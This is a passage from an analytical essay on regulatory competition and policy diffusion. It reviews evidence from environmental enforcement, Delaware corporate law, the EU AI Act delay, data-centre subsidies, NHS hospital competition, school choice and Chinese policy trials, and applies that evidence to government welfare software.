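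Konisky found that states did respond to their competitors, but followed them up as well as down. A survey of senior state officials in his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, also indicated that agencies respond to rival states. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), he checked for a race to the bottom among the states most vulnerable to one, looking separately at those with small, slow-growing or polluting economies and those whose industries could move easily. Small states were somewhat more responsive, but the other differences didn't predict a race to the bottom.

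Competition looked more harmful in surface mining. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not, Konisky notes, when it was laxer. Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* and found the same one-sided pattern in both.

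This is now the strongest evidence for a race to the bottom among the states, and it comes partly from someone whose earlier work had pointed the other way. It covers a longer period but leaves out water and hazardous waste, so it doesn't show that Konisky was wrong about either.

In a European study, *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, Holzinger and Sommerer compared environmental policy in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. They found that standards rose and that governments sought common rules when competition was imminent. They studied adopted policies, however, whereas the American studies measured enforcement. A government can adopt stricter rules and neglect to enforce them, and voters will notice a new law much more easily than a missing inspection.

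### Delaware and its rivals

An American company can choose which state's company law governs it without moving its offices, so business is almost perfectly mobile in this case. Most of the largest public companies choose Delaware, which earns well over a billion dollars a year from their taxes and fees. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, and he called for national standards, according to the encyclopaedia article *Race to the bottom*.

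Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares that came with poor legal protection. Managers who chose a state with lax laws would find it harder to raise money, so states would compete to offer good law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supported Winter's argument. But Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that this advantage had faded.

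In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether states were competing at all. They found that almost no state besides Delaware was trying to attract public companies. Businesses could move freely, but most states had little to gain from attracting them because they charged too little for incorporation to make money from it. They also hadn't built specialist courts to rival Delaware's.

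Delaware has since faced more serious competition from Nevada and Texas. Nevada has long offered directors strong protection from lawsuits. Texas opened a business court in 2024, the same year Tesla moved its legal home there after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend their deals and harder for other investors to obtain company records. Two months later, Texas let public companies bar shareholders from suing directors on the company's behalf unless they own at least 3% of the stock, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars at Tesla.

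Delaware's supreme court upheld the state's new law in early 2026, and Delaware remained the leader by a wide margin. But the recent changes have mostly been aimed at attracting managers and controlling shareholders, which seems to fit Cary's account better than Winter's. Winter may still be right that investors will pay less for the shares. People who claim benefits don't have even that protection, because no market puts a price on how a state treats them.

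### How strict rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can also raise standards. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers complied so they could sell cars there. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere, and sometimes a reason to support them, since the rules would burden competitors who hadn't. Vogel called this the California effect. The effect depends on a large, rich market whose government wants strict rules and can keep out products that break them.

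In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar process, which she named the Brussels effect, in which firms apply European Union rules worldwide even if no other government adopts them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers globally after the EU required them. Bradford lists five conditions for the effect: a large market, a government able to enforce its rules, the will to make them strict, a target that can't move away, and a product that is costly to make in different versions. Moving a factory can free a company from a labour law, but not from rules on what it sells to 450 million European customers.

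The last condition matters a lot for public-sector AI systems. A vendor usually has to adapt welfare software to each agency's rules and records, so it can add safeguards for a Dutch city and leave them out for a buyer elsewhere. It is harder to make separate versions of the underlying general-purpose model for different buyers, so rules on how developers train and test such models might spread further.

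### Competing over AI rules

Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce harder, and companies can respond by leaving the market. Across many countries, this may lead to a variety of tolerable local rules, agreed common rules, one power's rules spreading everywhere, or separate national markets. At every stage, companies may also capture the regulator, so that the rules serve them.

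The model is useful for analysing the EU's AI Act, which treats many of the systems governments use on people as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public services, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems used in law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems in use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues.

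Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, the trade body Leaseurope reports. The duties will therefore apply to a welfare office's software sixteen months later than planned.

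Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that supporters of the omnibus spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the Act demands too much and complains that the delay only buys time. Banks were among those that benefited, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy 2026) reports their relief. Yet a European bank can hardly move its customers out of Europe, so its gain comes more from the business influence that Lancieri and colleagues describe than from any real threat to leave.

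There was also a practical reason for delay. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act depends on technical standards that somebody has to finish. The Commission first wanted to tie the new start date to whether the system was ready, but lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Rules that nobody knows how to follow wouldn't have helped claimants much, but someone whom a high-risk system wrongly refuses in early 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable promised.

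The omnibus added a ban, effective in December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, so it wasn't a general retreat. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026). For high-risk systems, Europe has postponed its standards more than it has lowered them, although a second postponement would make this distinction hard to defend.

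In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Lancieri and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar state AI rules for ten years, which they see as part of an effort to attract AI investment. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. As of mid-August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues still found no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of the binding rules came from states.

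Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, would end competition among the states. It could help residents if the national rules were good, since developers couldn't play one state off against another. The 2025 proposal would have limited how strict state rules could be without setting a national minimum. States have placed similar limits on themselves. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) finds that economic competition helped spread laws forbidding state agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Policymakers in Washington were courting AI developers and their investors. Residents kept whatever protection their own state had passed, which in many states was little.

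Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe's rules will spread worldwide soon and expect countries to insist on their own rules for the issues that matter most to them. Companies may also stay out of Europe. The FII Institute, which runs investment conferences and is critical of the Act, reports that the medical AI company OpenEvidence left the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk. Such withdrawals protect residents from any harm the product might have caused, but also deny them its possible benefits.

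### Paying for data centres

Governments also compete for the data centres that run AI. At least 36 American states offered tax exemptions for them by 2025, according to the watchdog Good Jobs First. An operator can choose among many sites before it builds but can't move the building afterwards, so it has the most bargaining power at the start and uses it to ask for long-lasting commitments. Virginia's sales-tax exemption runs until 2035, and the largest investors can extend it to 2050.

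Virginia has the world's biggest concentration of data centres. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission put the cost of the sales tax exemption for data centres at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The industry supported about 74,000 jobs, mostly during construction, while a typical large centre employed only about 50 people once running. Some counties did very well, and in one, data centres supplied 31% of local revenue. But the commission warned that growing demand for power could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

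So residents of the host county may gain from lower property taxes or better schools, while people across the state help pay for the exemption and the grid. This resembles Sinn's port. However, the commission found that the exemption influenced where companies built, so Virginia did get something in return.

Opposition to data centres has grown as their downsides have become easier to see. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In February 2026, the governor of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on new data-centre tax breaks. Residents can hear the cooling fans and read their electricity bills, so their objections have a better chance of succeeding against data centres than against welfare software.

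### Which way the race goes

Kathryn Harrison, whose 2006 work Konisky summarises, proposes that regulatory competition depends on whether a firm can credibly threaten to move, how much the move would matter, and what politicians would lose by giving in. This fits the cases fairly well. A company that hasn't yet built its data centre can credibly threaten a small county that it will go elsewhere, while a bank with millions of European customers would find it harder to convince the EU that it will leave. Delaware would lose more revenue if companies left than would a state that never charged them much.

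Two other conditions seem to matter as much. Standards tend to fall when a rule applies only where a firm is located, because the firm can move and keep selling to the same customers. They can rise when the rule applies wherever the firm sells, provided the market is big enough that firms would rather comply than leave it. A government is also more likely to keep its standards when the people who would be harmed live in its jurisdiction, can see the harm and can vote. Minimum standards can limit the damage where these conditions aren't met, but Konisky and Woods' results suggest that states may still compete over how hard they enforce them.

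This means that competition for business should mostly improve the government AI systems that businesses use. Investors, like the engineers Abu Dhabi wants to attract, will notice a slow permit long before they notice a wrongly refused benefit claim.

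## When public services compete, what happens to outcomes users cannot see?

The effects of competition are easier to isolate among public services than among countries or states, which differ in so many other ways. Hospitals, schools and inspection garages have competed for users within a single country or city, sometimes under rules that changed on a known date. Researchers have checked what happened to the outcomes users could see and to some they couldn't.

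### Two models of the problem

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure only some of what matters. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but reveal little about whether pupils are becoming more curious, and a teacher who drills a class for the test has less time for everything else.

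A simplified version of their model has two tasks. Staff put effort m into a task that their employer measures and effort h into one that stays hidden. They get satisfaction s from each unit of either, plus a reward b for each unit of m, and their effort costs them ½m² + ½h² + kmh. Here k is positive if the tasks get in each other's way and negative if they help each other. Staff do best for themselves by choosing

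m = [s(1 − k) + b] / (1 − k²)

h = [s(1 − k) − kb] / (1 − k²)

With s = 6 and k = 0.5, staff who get no reward put 4 units of effort into each task. A reward of b = 3 raises m to 8 and lowers h to 2. But if k is −0.5, the same reward raises h from 12 to 14.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary when the hidden work is important and competes with the measured work for people's attention. Competition between hospitals acts like the reward b, because a hospital with shorter queues wins more patients or a bigger contract. Competition should therefore harm hidden outcomes where k is positive and help them where k is negative, so its effect may differ between services.

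In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) analyse government contracting, with prisons as their main example. No contract can specify everything that matters. Suppose a contract fixes the number of guards but not their experience, and the contractor can save $1 million by hiring novices, which leads to extra violence that does $1.5 million of harm. The contractor keeps the saving and other people suffer the violence, so it hires the novices, and society is $0.5 million worse off. A public manager would need permission to make the cut and would keep little of the saving, so they have less reason to make it. But they also have less reason to look for harmless savings or better ways to run the prison, so the model doesn't always favour public provision.

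More bidders wouldn't solve this problem. A bidder who plans to hire novices can underbid one who doesn't, and the government may not find out why until the contract is running. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny are more hopeful about services such as schools, where users can judge quality themselves and go elsewhere.

### Hospitals that competed on price and waiting

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides the best evidence, because it has introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. Before 1991, local health authorities ran the hospitals. The government then turned hospitals into separate public bodies, which had to win contracts from those authorities and from some general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who refer patients to hospital. These buyers negotiated prices with the hospitals. According to Propper's *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*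 (2013), buyers mainly wanted more patients treated and shorter waits, and the public had no information on the quality of care.

*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that faced more and less competition, both in years when the government promoted competition and in years when it discouraged it. An early version (2003) covers 1991 to 1999 and measures competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell, but more patients died after heart attacks. The gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the gains from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare put at 7%.

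The first model predicts this when k is positive. A heart-attack patient usually goes to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital that treats heart attacks badly loses little business. Its managers could have made this care worse without wanting to, by moving staff and money towards the planned operations that buyers were asking about.

Hospitals treat much more than heart attacks, and Propper and colleagues accept that competition may have raised quality overall if planned care improved enough. It is also unclear how such a weak market could have done so much damage. According to Bevan and Skellern's *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (2011), Julian Le Grand and colleagues evaluated the reforms in the 1990s and found little measurable change of any kind. Hospitals couldn't keep any surplus they made, so they had little to gain from winning business. But the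 timing of the gap in deaths is hard to explain without competition.

### The same service with fixed prices

The Labour government discouraged competition among hospitals after 1997, then brought it back in England in stages from 2002. From January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose among several hospitals, and from 2008 they could choose any qualified provider in the country.

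| | 1991–97 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some GPs | Patients, usually with their GP |
| Price of planned care | Negotiated | Fixed by the government |
| Public information on quality | Almost none | Waiting times, infections and death rates |
| Surpluses | Hospitals couldn't keep them | Hospitals with good ratings could |
| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower in two studies, no clear effect in a third |

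*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studies how deaths changed after the 2006 reform. An earlier version (2011) compares 162 hospitals in the 2003 and 2007 financial years. It measures market concentration by squaring each hospital's share of an area's patients and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 1 and four equal hospitals score 0.25. Good hospitals may attract more patients, which would alter these shares, so Gaynor and colleagues predicted the shares from distance and other facts unrelated to quality.

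After the reform, a hospital with a concentration score 10% lower had about 2.5% fewer deaths among its heart-attack patients, enough to lower a death rate of 13.2% to about 12.9%. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7%, patients went home slightly sooner, and hospitals spent no more. Long waits and infections with the superbug MRSA didn't change detectably, though a national campaign had already cut waiting.

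Gaynor and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003, which supports their finding. However, the heart-attack result depends partly on their adjustments for differences in patients and staffing. Without those adjustments, the estimated effect on deaths in hospital was less than half as large and could have been due to chance, though the effect on deaths from all causes was still clear.

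Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing trends in deaths before and after mid-2006 among 433,325 heart-attack patients treated at 227 hospital sites between 2002 and 2008. Before the reform, the trends were much the same in more and less competitive areas. Afterwards, the death rate fell faster where competition was stronger, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year in places where competition was one standard deviation higher. The national death rate fell by about 0.6 points a year over the whole period.

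### Patients who don't choose

The prime minister, David Cameron, cited this research while defending a bill to extend competition in the NHS. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) replied in The Lancet with *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, and Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener continued the criticism on an LSE blog. They pointed out that people don't choose where to have a heart attack, and that fewer than half of the patients in a 2008 survey remembered being given any choice even for planned care. They saw no reason why choosing where to have a hip replaced should help heart attack patients, and thought better prevention and new treatments for blocked arteries were a more likely explanation.

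In *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*, Bloom, Cooper and colleagues jointly replied that they had measured deaths from heart attacks precisely because these patients don't choose their hospital. If they had measured deaths after planned surgery, a good hospital might have looked bad because sicker patients chose it. They expected competition for patients having planned treatment to improve management throughout the hospital, and even patients who don't switch hospitals may benefit if managers fear losing others. Cooper's team had controlled for the new artery treatment, and Gaynor's had found that allowing for changes in heart care made the estimated effect of competition larger. Both teams had also tried more than one measure of competition.

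The reply answers most of the statistical objections well. Propper had also used similar methods to show that competition increased deaths in the 1990s, so she was hardly committed to finding the opposite. But it was still unclear how competition for planned operations could affect emergency care.

Better management is the most likely way that competition between hospitals improves outcomes. Nicholas Bloom, Propper and two colleagues interviewed hospital managers and staff about how they ran their hospitals. Governments avoid closing hospitals in marginal constituencies, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers used this difference to estimate that one extra rival improved management by 0.4 standard deviations and cut heart-attack deaths by 9.5%. Bevan and Skellern suggest that hospitals in marginal areas may instead do better because nobody is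 threatening to close them.

Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, also found that the link between planned and emergency care was poorly understood. He added that researchers had neglected the opening and closing of hospitals, which is the source of much of competition's potential benefit. The studies are therefore better evidence that competition puts pressure on existing hospitals than that it closes bad ones.

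Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, covered a longer period, from 2002 to 2010, and studied 288,279 heart attacks, 214,103 strokes and 91,005 hip fractures in people aged 35 to 74. They distinguished between types of heart attack and stroke, and allowed the effects of age and illness on survival to change over time. The reform had no statistically clear effect on deaths from heart attack or stroke, though both estimates pointed towards fewer deaths. It cut deaths after hip fracture by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the plausible range for that reduction ran from almost nothing to 1.22 points.

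The hip-fracture result makes sense because the surgeons who repair broken hips often also do planned hip replacements, which hospitals were competing for. Informed patients can therefore improve care for others who use the same operating theatre. The benefit was larger for patients from poorer areas.

Patients may have done less well after planned hip and knee surgery. Moscelli and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Skellern, which found that competition reduced the improvement these patients reported after surgery. Their own earlier work found slightly more emergency readmissions. But *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, by Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, found that the reform saved lives in heart bypass surgery. Overall, the evidence suggests that the second market did less harm than the first and probably some good, but the large fall in heart-attack deaths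 is less certain than it appeared in the early studies.

### How much the rules explain

Fixed prices should encourage hospitals to compete on quality because they can't compete on price. Suppose the government pays £3,000 for an operation that costs £2,500. A hospital that spends £50,000 a year on better care breaks even if this attracts 100 extra patients. If patients and their GPs can't see the improvement, no extra patients come and the hospital loses £50,000. So a fixed price rewards quality only when the price is above the cost of treatment and patients or their GPs notice the quality.

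American evidence mostly fits this. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices, and most studies find that its patients do better where hospitals compete. Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite for heart attacks and pneumonia around Los Angeles. They thought Medicare paid hospitals there too little for heart-attack patients, which would mean hospitals lost money by attracting more of them.

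In England, prices, information and hospitals' incentives all changed, and NHS funding was growing by about 5% a year, so comparing the two periods can't show which change mattered most. Information is a strong candidate, but Bevan and Skellern report that patients made little use of the available information and that GPs relied on their own knowledge of hospitals. But Gaynor and colleagues found that hospitals with lower death rates gained more patients after the reform, so some information did affect where patients went.

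Heart-attack survival was also much less hidden by then. The government had begun publishing hospitals' death rates in 1999, so managers knew that others could see them. The later studies are good evidence about what competition can do once an outcome is measured and published, but weaker evidence about outcomes that nobody measures. The NHS didn't start asking patients how much surgery had helped them until April 2009, and Skellern found that competition harmed this outcome.

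### What parents can tell about schools

Even when users choose a service for themselves, they may reward something other than its quality. A school can get good exam results by teaching well or by admitting pupils who would do well anywhere. If parents can't tell the difference, a head teacher may gain more from recruiting strong pupils than from improving lessons.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, using applications to New York City's public high schools, where families rank up to twelve programmes and a central system assigns places. They inferred parents' preferences from the rankings, then estimated how much each school improved test scores, graduation and college attendance, adjusting for differences between the pupils who applied.

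Parents preferred schools with high-achieving pupils. Those schools also tended to improve results more, so parents who chose this way often found an effective school. But among schools with equally strong pupils, parents showed no preference for the more effective ones. A school that improved its teaching without changing its intake would therefore probably attract few extra applications.

Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging evidence in Trinidad and Tobago. In *What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?*, they compared similar pupils whom the national system had assigned to different secondary schools, using later records of exams, arrests, teenage births and employment. Schools that raised exam scores did not reliably reduce arrests and teenage births or increase employment. Parents nevertheless preferred schools that improved each of these outcomes, even after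 the researchers accounted for the strength of the other pupils. The choices of low-achieving pupils' parents were more closely related to the outcomes other than exams.

So people who use a service may still see an outcome that doesn't appear in any official table. The two studies used different methods, but local knowledge could also explain some of the difference between their findings. In a small country with long-established schools, many parents know how former pupils turned out, whereas New York had hundreds of programmes, many of them new. Benefit claimants may also learn from each other which office loses documents, but they usually can't take their claim to another office.

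### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, drivers have to get their cars' emissions tested and can choose which private garage does it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyses 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

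The study couldn't randomly assign competitors to garages, so some of the difference in pass rates may come from the kinds of places where garages cluster. But garages also lose customers after failing their cars, which suggests that competition gives them a reason to be lenient. Drivers know whether their own car passed, but the people who breathe the exhaust can't see which garages are cheating and have no say in which garage does the test.

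Fixed prices pushed hospitals to compete on quality, because patients wanted to survive. The state also limited what garages could charge, which left them less scope to compete on price, but this pushed them towards leniency because drivers wanted it. An agency that buys benefits software is in the driver's position because it chooses the vendor and pays, while most of the harm from mistakes falls on claimants.

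### A benefits algorithm

None of these studies tested software that decides benefit claims, so what follows is an inference from other services. The buyer of such software can easily see some of its outcomes, but others are largely hidden.

| Outcome | What the agency can see before it renews the contract |
|---|---|
| Cost | The price of the software and the staff time it saves |
| Speed | How long claims take |
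| Fraud found | The number of claims refused as fraudulent, including any honest ones that nobody challenged |
| Wrongful refusals | Mostly those that claimants appeal and win |
| People who never apply | Almost nothing, because they leave no record |

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit, 300 of them fraudulently, and the agency refuses every claim that the software flags. System A flags 400 claims and catches 200 of the frauds, so 200 honest people lose their benefits. System B flags 1,500 and catches 270, so 1,230 honest people lose theirs. If one in ten of the honest people refused appeals and wins, the agency is left with 380 refusals that look like fraud under A and 1,377 under B. B seems to find more than three times as much fraud as A, but it actually finds 35% more and refuses about six times as many honest people.

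Other improvements, such as software that reads payslips more accurately, can both save staff time and prevent wrongful refusals. This is the case where k is negative. A longer online form is more worrying because it may put off enough people to reduce the agency's workload, and those who give up will not be counted among its errors.

Benefits software resembles the first hospital market more than the second. Vendors compete partly on price, and the agency chooses on the claimants' behalf and may have no count of wrongful refusals to publish. Competition would probably make these systems cheaper and faster, but could easily make them worse at recognising valid claims. Appeals offer some protection, but only to people who use them. Unlike the hospitals of the 1990s, agencies can keep a record of every refusal and have someone recheck a random sample. They would need a separate survey to find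 people who never applied.

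## Do governments copy what works elsewhere?

A government can face competition even if nobody moves or switches provider, because its voters can compare it with other governments. If one state pays benefit claims in a week and a neighbouring state takes two months, voters in the slower state may ask why. Economists call this pressure yardstick competition. It could help people who can't leave, and it gives officials a reason to find out what works elsewhere and copy it.

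### What voters can compare

The standard study, *Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1995), is about American governors and taxes. It starts from the fact that a governor knows what public services cost and voters don't, so when taxes rise, voters can't easily tell whether costs have gone up or the governor is wasting money.

Suppose a state's services cost $1,000 per person in a cheap year and $1,200 in an expensive one, and both kinds of year are equally common. Half of all governors charge what the services cost, and the other half add $200 to spend on their friends. A tax of $1,000 must come from an honest governor, and a tax of $1,400 from a dishonest one. But a tax of $1,200 could mean an honest governor in an expensive year or a dishonest one in a cheap year. These are equally likely, so voters have no reason to think a replacement would be better.

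Now suppose voters can also see the tax in a neighbouring state with the same costs. If the neighbour charges $1,000, the year must be cheap, and a governor who charges $1,200 is dishonest. In a cheap year, a dishonest governor can therefore overcharge undetected only if the neighbour's governor is dishonest too, which halves the chance. More generally, if a share p of governors is honest, the comparison multiplies that chance by (1 − p).

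In Besley and Case's model, governors can anticipate this, and many dishonest ones take less so that their taxes don't stand out. Others decide that re-election is hopeless and take as much as they can, but voters at least remove them sooner.

The 1992 version of the study tests this on 48 states between 1960 and 1989. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but a similar rise in neighbouring states roughly cancelled the effect. States also tended to raise taxes when their neighbours did, by 7 to 65 cents for each dollar of the neighbours' increase, depending on the data and method. The range is wide, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

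Later studies of elections elsewhere had mixed results. Vermeir (2006), in *Tax policy and yardstick voting*, notes that Revelli found no sign of such comparisons in British local elections between 1979 and 1990, while Bosch and Solé-Ollé, who studied more than 3,000 municipalities, found that property tax rises reduced incumbents' votes.

Yardstick competition works only if voters know how their own government is doing, how a neighbouring government is doing on the same measure, and whether the two face similar conditions. Taxes are among the easiest cases. Besley and Case assume in their model that service quality is fixed, and they acknowledge that their data include no measure of it.

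This gap matters a lot for welfare software. Suppose a governor buys a system that wrongly refuses enough claims to cut taxes by $50 per person. Voters who compare only taxes will conclude that their governor wastes less money than the neighbouring governor. The neighbouring governor then has a reason to buy the same system, so yardstick competition would help a harmful product spread.

Voters may also overlook decisions that prevent harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. People remember getting a cheque for a new roof, but may never know that a flood defence saved them from needing one.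 Similarly, a minister who pays for thorough tests of welfare software before launch may get no credit for preventing a scandal, while one who compensates the victims of a scandal may get some.

### What officials do with evidence

Officials may copy good policies even when voters aren't paying attention. The Children's Health Insurance Program, which helps American states insure children from lower-income families, left many of the details to the states. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied pairs of states from 1998 to 2001 and found that states were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. So copying can favour what works, at least where success is fairly easy to see, as it was here because surveys already counted the uninsured children in each state.

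But Volden also found that evidence of success mattered more when a change lowered costs than when it raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. Agencies usually choose welfare software, and a system that wrongly denies benefits to fewer people may well raise costs. Both findings therefore suggest that evidence of success would have less influence on which software agencies choose.

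Many politicians seem interested in research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, gave Brazilian mayors and other local officials lottery tickets that they could trade for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36. About a quarter didn't change their minds at all after seeing the results, but most did, and they gave more weight to larger studies.

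Hjort and colleagues then tested whether evidence changes policy. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, they invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In Peru, such letters had raised compliance by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group used reminders. Attending the session had raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

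This is encouraging, because 45 minutes is not much. But Hjort and colleagues accept that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence did. Reminder letters are also cheap, easy to send and good for the budget, so a mayor could favour them without caring about residents. A new system shown to prevent wrongful refusals would treat claimants more fairly, but would quite possibly cost the government more.

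American cities were less responsive to evidence, even from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. The trials aimed, for example, to get people to pay bills on time or to recruit a more diverse police force. City staff had helped design the new messages, which were cheap and had already cleared any political objections. Two to six years later, the cities were using the new version in only 27% of cases.

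| Type of trial | Cities still using the new version |
|---|---|
| New version seemed to do worse | 25% |
| It seemed to do better, but this could be chance | 25% |
| It clearly did better | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message before the trial | 67% |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance. Whether a city already sent a message mattered far more. Changing an existing reminder only meant changing the wording, while a new message needed somebody to keep sending it. Cities that dropped a new message generally sent nothing in its place.

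DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap, such as printing costs and better-run departments. But the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when they compared trials within the same city. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom of the list.

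Because of this inertia, the outcomes the cities were targeting improved by an average of only about 0.9 percentage points. They would have improved by 2.7 points if the cities had kept every message that worked.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found that evidence seemed to have more effect on cities that were already sending some kind of message, although they say another model could also explain this. An agency that already uses software to assess claims might therefore readily adopt a better version, but it might accept a worse one almost as readily if it arrived as a routine update. In terms of Price's equation, benefit and growth had at best a weak positive covariance in the American trials, even though the benefit had been measured and each city had been given the results.

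### What China learned from its trials

China has tested new policies on a far larger scale. Since the 1980s, its central government has often tried a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) conclude that these trials gave the government a biased picture of what worked. The figures below come from the paper's 2021 version, which covers 633 trials between 1980 and 2020.

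More than 80% of the trials took place in richer-than-average areas. The government's guidance calls for representative sites, but ambitious local politicians sought out trials, and ministers favoured places where they had political connections. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer areas to incentives like these.

Local officials also tried unusually hard to make the trials succeed, since success could help them win promotion. They spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area during a trial. When a policy later went national, the places that adopted it didn't increase their spending in the same way.

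The central government could have allowed for all this, but it apparently didn't do so fully. Wang and Yang found that policies were more likely to go national after changes at trial sites that didn't make the policies themselves any better. When a county's revenue from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the chance rose by 2.9 percentage points. When a much more ambitious local leader arrived during the trial, it rose by about 7 points.

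Once policies went national, their average effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller than in the trials. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in the trials would add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere. This drop belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A vendor will want to test its welfare software in a well-run city with tidy records, and may send its best engineers to help. The next city to use the software may be less well run, with messier records and no help from those engineers.

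Even so, trials in more varied places can reveal problems. More than 1,100 counties tried a reform that gave them more control over their budgets. The early sites were mostly rich and did well, but the poorer counties that joined later did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the benefits and harms would have roughly cancelled out across the country. The government never extended the reform nationwide.

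Competition between officials can also discourage them from copying each other. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used 3.7 million Chinese government documents to trace how policies spread. They found that about 80% of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 came from local governments, and that about two-thirds of these spread to several other cities within three years. But cities were less likely to learn from each other when their leaders had similar ages and careers, and so were probably rivals for promotion. For example, Shanghai auctioned licence plates to limit the number of cars, while Beijing held a lottery.

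Adoption of a policy elsewhere also fell by about 40% as soon as the politician who had created it left office. If other cities had been choosing policies purely on merit, the departure shouldn't have mattered so much. Much of the earlier adoption seems to have been due to the politician's salesmanship.

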